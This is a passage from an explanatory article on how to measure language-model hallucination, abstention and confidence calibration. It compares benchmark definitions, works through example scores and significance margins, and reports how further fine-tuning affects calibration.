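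A test of 100 questions is small, though. If each model had its own random sample of 100, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about 14 points, so A's lead of 10 could easily be luck. The margin for the difference in error rates would be about 11 points, much smaller than B's advantage of 30. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows these margins.

### Making the model answer what it declined

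The counts don't show whether B was right to abstain. To find out, developers can ask it the 40 declined questions again and tell it to make its best guess.

If B gets 10 right and 30 wrong when made to answer the questions it abstained on, it can answer as many questions correctly as A. Its lower accuracy then comes entirely from abstaining, which withheld 10 of the 60 right answers it could have given. For a user whose answer threshold is 50%, those abstentions raised B's score by 20 points. If B instead gets 34 right and 6 wrong, it abstained mostly on questions it could answer correctly, which lowered its score for the same user by 28 points.

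Both patterns occur in real models. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on the questions it had declined, it was wrong about nine times in ten. Che and colleagues' collapsed models were right at least 94% of the time on the questions they had learned to decline. Counting abstentions alone would not have distinguished these two cases.

B may still be abstaining too often even if it gets an average of 10 out of 40 right. It might have a 25% chance on every one of those questions, in which case it should decline them all at a 50% threshold. Or it might always get the same 10 right and the other 30 wrong, in which case it should have answered those 10. Developers can tell these cases apart by asking each question ten times. They should also repeat the questions that B did answer, using the same "best guess" prompt, to check that the new wording hasn't changed its accuracy by itself.

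### Checking the stated confidence

A model that gives a confidence with each answer also needs tests of calibration and discrimination. Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy within bands of similar confidence. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can get zero calibration error by giving the same confidence every time, as long as that number equals its overall accuracy. For example, two models might each get 60 of 100 questions right. Model C gives 60% confidence for every answer. Model D gives 90% for 50 answers and gets 45 of them right, and gives 30% for the other 50 and gets 15 right.

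| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Right / wrong answers shown at a 50% threshold | 60 / 40 | 45 / 5 |

C assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers, so its confidence can't help decide which answers to display. AUROC shows this, and the Brier score partly does. Someone who displays only answers above a confidence threshold most needs to know how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a report that gives only calibration error leaves that out.

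Calibration can also look perfect when errors in different subjects cancel out. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in 50 history answers and 50 medical ones, and gets 90% of the history right but only half of the medicine. Overall, 70% of the 100 answers are right, but someone asking medical questions would be badly misled. Developers should calculate calibration separately for each subject that matters to them.

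That requires many answers. The usual 95% margin of error for a band with *n* answers, of which a share *p* is right, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model gives 100 answers with a stated confidence of 60% and gets 50% of them right, it may still be well calibrated at that confidence level, because the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to ±5 points takes about 384 answers, and ±3 points takes about 1,070.

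The calibration error adds up the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of direction, so chance alone makes it positive. A perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 answers, spread evenly over ten bands, would show an error of about 0.03 on average. On a test of that size, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two methods is therefore very weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

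### What the benchmarks call a hallucination

Developers usually compare models on public benchmarks, which use the same three counts in different ways. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

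wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions that Google researchers selected from OpenAI's SimpleQA in 2025. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals

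2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions)

Here is how models A and B compare on each definition:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, out of all questions | 40% | 10% |
| Wrong, out of attempted questions | 40% | 17% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 100% | 20% |
| F1 (SimpleQA Verified) | 60 | 62.5 |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 40 |

A headline could report model A's "hallucination rate" as 40% or 100%, depending on the definition. Under the AA-Omniscience definition, any model that never abstains and never gives a partial answer has a rate of 100%, even if it gets 99 questions out of 100 right. A model with 10 right answers, 20 errors and 70 abstentions has a rate of 22%. The rate is useful for studying abstention, but it's a poor guide to which model to trust unless accuracy is reported with it.

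F1 can reward guesses that are probably wrong. An extra attempt with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever *p* exceeds half the current F1. A model that scores 60 gains from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right. Developers who tune a model to F1 will therefore make it much less cautious than a user needs if they want only answers that are at least 75% likely to be right.

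Pan and colleagues used AbstentionBench, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Its main measure is recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. The benchmark does not produce a hallucination rate. A model that declines every question gets 100% recall, so recall has to be read alongside precision, the share of the model's abstentions that were correct. If half the questions were answerable, that model's precision would be only 50%.

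HalluHard, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, tests longer answers in conversation. Researchers from EPFL, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. A claim passes only if the source it cites exists and supports it. A false description of a real paper therefore counts as a hallucination, though a short-answer test would never catch it.

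### Current results on AA-Omniscience

When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The leading models are now much more likely to answer correctly than to hallucinate. In October 2026, the company replaced the question set with version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy or had been public, adding new ones and revising those that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

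The table shows how four leading models scored on the new version of the benchmark. Some figures come from Artificial Analysis's (2026) review of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and others from the benchmark's page. The rest are calculated from the published scores: all the shares of wrong and declined answers, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate. Because of rounding, these calculated figures may be off by about a point, and Fable's rate by a few points.

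| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable and Argon are a real example of a pair like models A and B. Fable had the highest accuracy of any model on the test and Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but their net scores are equal because Fable gives about 20 more right answers and about 20 more wrong answers per 100 questions than Argon. Argon is the better choice when a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, and Fable is better when it does less.

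Argon's record-low rate doesn't make it the best choice for most cautious users either. Carbon gives about 10 more right answers per 100 questions and only two or three more wrong ones, so Argon is better only if a wrong answer does roughly four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That corresponds to answering only when the chance of being right is at least about 80%.

With 3,000 questions, the margin of error for accuracy is below two points, so these differences are not sampling noise. Changes in the question set matter more. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a hallucination rate of 15% on the older version, against 4% on the new one, while its accuracy hardly changed (50% and 48%). Ambiguous or faulty questions may have caused many of Argon's few errors. But GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%, so a correction for one model can't be applied to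 another, and comparisons across the two versions are best avoided.

Developers can run the test on their own models because the company has published a subset of similar questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. That agreement may weaken once models train on the public questions.

The benchmark also counts toward the company's general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the share of non-hallucinations a weight of 5%. Model A would contribute 6 points to its index score and model B 9, so the index rewards abstention, unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed. A model with Carbon's results would raise its score by guessing instead of abstaining only if the guess had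 more than about a 58% chance of being right.

Even so, 85% of the index measures other abilities. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon in November with a score of 65. Users can't tell from that lead whether Fable 5.2 abstains more than its predecessor.

### When answers are longer

HalluHard's published results date from early 2026 and cover models that their developers have since replaced, so they aren't current error rates. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, hallucinating in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. Web search reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate from 53.8% to 38.2%.

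Search helped only partly. On research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but 29.5% of cases still failed the content check. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's failure rates were 6.4% for references and 51.6% for content. The models had mostly stopped inventing papers but still attributed details to real papers that don't contain them. An abstention reward for short factual answers gives a model no practice at leaving out such details.

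Hallucinations also became more common as conversations went on, except in programming, probably because follow-up questions there tend to be narrower. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, because the model treats its own earlier replies as context. A developer whose model abstains well on single questions should test it again on the third turn of a conversation.

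The most useful evidence on abstention comes from a smaller experiment with 350 short questions. Models tended to decline questions about things the researchers had made up, but they answered far more often, and wrongly, when asked about something real but obscure, such as a rarely cited paper or an artwork in a local gallery. The researchers suggest that the fragments models saw in training are enough to trigger an answer but not enough to make it correct.

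A model trained on unanswerable questions may reliably abstain when asked about invented people or false premises, but still fabricate details about a real minor politician. High recall on AbstentionBench is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain on real questions it can't answer correctly. A test set needs answerable questions about obscure facts as well as unanswerable ones.

### What developers' own results show

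Developers publish tests of their models in documents called system cards or model cards. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report, gives the factuality results from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged factual errors. Individual claims were correct 23% more often than with GPT-5.4, but factual errors in replies fell by only 3%. One possible explanation is that the newer model made more claims per reply. OpenAI notes that these conversations don't represent ordinary use.

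These numbers measure errors and don't separate a model that knows more from one that abstains more. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the older version of AA-Omniscience, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86% on the questions it didn't get right. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrong and declined or partly answered only 6%. OpenAI's claim of better factuality is compatible with this poor abstention result. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra got 63% right and about 19% wrong on the same version, improving in both accuracy and abstention.

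In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the model card and a 217-page safety report that hallucinations are down in Google's new model. He also complains that many scores are hard to interpret and that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. He summarises the card's account of training as the usual data sources and typical methods, which doesn't show whether Google rewarded abstention.

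The scores suggest that the training may have worked. On the older AA-Omniscience, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 55% right with a hallucination rate of 50%, which implies that it got about 22.5% wrong. Argon got 50% right and about 7.5% wrong. Per 100 questions, it gave 5 fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones than Gemini. Raising the confidence a model needs before it answers would have this effect. But the two models differ in many other ways, and an instruction in the system prompt or a check before each reply could have the same effect, so the scores don't prove that Argon was trained to abstain.

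Anthropic used the +1/0/−1 score in a 2026 evaluation, according to Horokh and Rizzo's lecture notes. This is evidence that the company measures abstention, but not that it rewards abstention in training. Showing that a developer trained for abstention or calibration would require a statement about the reward or the training data, or a comparison of the same model with and without that training.

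### New subjects

Good results on the training subject often don't carry over to other subjects. RLCR's calibration error was much higher on questions unlike those it trained on, and Wei and colleagues' models still gave more wrong answers than right ones on one unfamiliar question set. A thorough test therefore includes subjects both close to and far from the training material.

Simple baselines make the results easier to judge. One is a model that declines every question, which scores 0 whatever the penalty. Wu and colleagues' mathematics model scored far below this on SimpleQA. Another is a constant confidence equal to the average accuracy *p* on the new subject, which has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). A model with a worse Brier score gives its users less information than that constant would.

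Calibration and discrimination need different fixes if they fail on a new subject. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for one group of answers and 50% for another, but gets 50% and 20% of them right. It still ranks the groups correctly, so a developer can correct the numbers by relabelling 80% as 50% and 50% as 20%. A few hundred graded answers at each stated confidence level are enough to do this. If AUROC has fallen to 0.5, both groups are right equally often and relabelling can't separate them. The developer then needs to train the model further or measure its confidence another way.

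### After later training

Developers often train a model further after abstention or calibration training, and customers fine-tune it on their own material. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measured how further training affects a model's stated confidence. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers for each, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100.

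Before fine-tuning, the model got 53.5% of the multiple-choice questions about the authors right. Standard fine-tuning taught it the new facts but raised its Brier score by 14.7 points, or about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares this with some of the alternatives tested.

| Fine-tuning method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
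|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| STM (leaves out the hardest words) | 53.8% | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH (their own method) | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |

LoRA, the low-compute method that many customers use, protected calibration no better than standard fine-tuning did. STM preserved calibration almost completely, but only because the model learned almost nothing.

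FINCH changes the size of each training step. Prashant and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, a limit on how much one step can damage old abilities. This limit depends mainly on the step size times the square root of the current loss. They therefore set the step size in inverse proportion to that square root, so the model takes small steps while its loss on the new facts is high and larger ones as the loss falls. This kept most of the TruthfulQA accuracy, but more than half of the damage to the Brier score remained.

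Some of that damage comes from lost accuracy. If a model is nearly certain of everything, each answer that turns from right to wrong adds almost a full point to the total squared error. The 13.9-percentage-point fall in accuracy under standard fine-tuning could then account for nearly all of the 14.7-point rise. Under FINCH, the Brier score rose by 9.1 points while accuracy fell by only 2.6, so the model's confidence must have become less accurate too.

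Because Qwen3-4B had received no special calibration training before this experiment, the result doesn't show how quickly a skill learned through RLCR or ConfTuner would fade. Abstention can fade, since ordinary reinforcement learning in Shi and colleagues' experiments removed most of the refusals their models had started with. To check how durable their own training is, developers can fine-tune a copy of the finished model on a typical customer's data and repeat the whole test, including the forced answers.

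Mixing some of the original training data into later stages is a common way to prevent forgetting. Prashant and colleagues note that this is rarely possible for pretraining data, which most developers keep private. Calibration data is easier to reuse, because the developer who made it still has the questions and reference answers and can use them to make new labels for the fine-tuned model.
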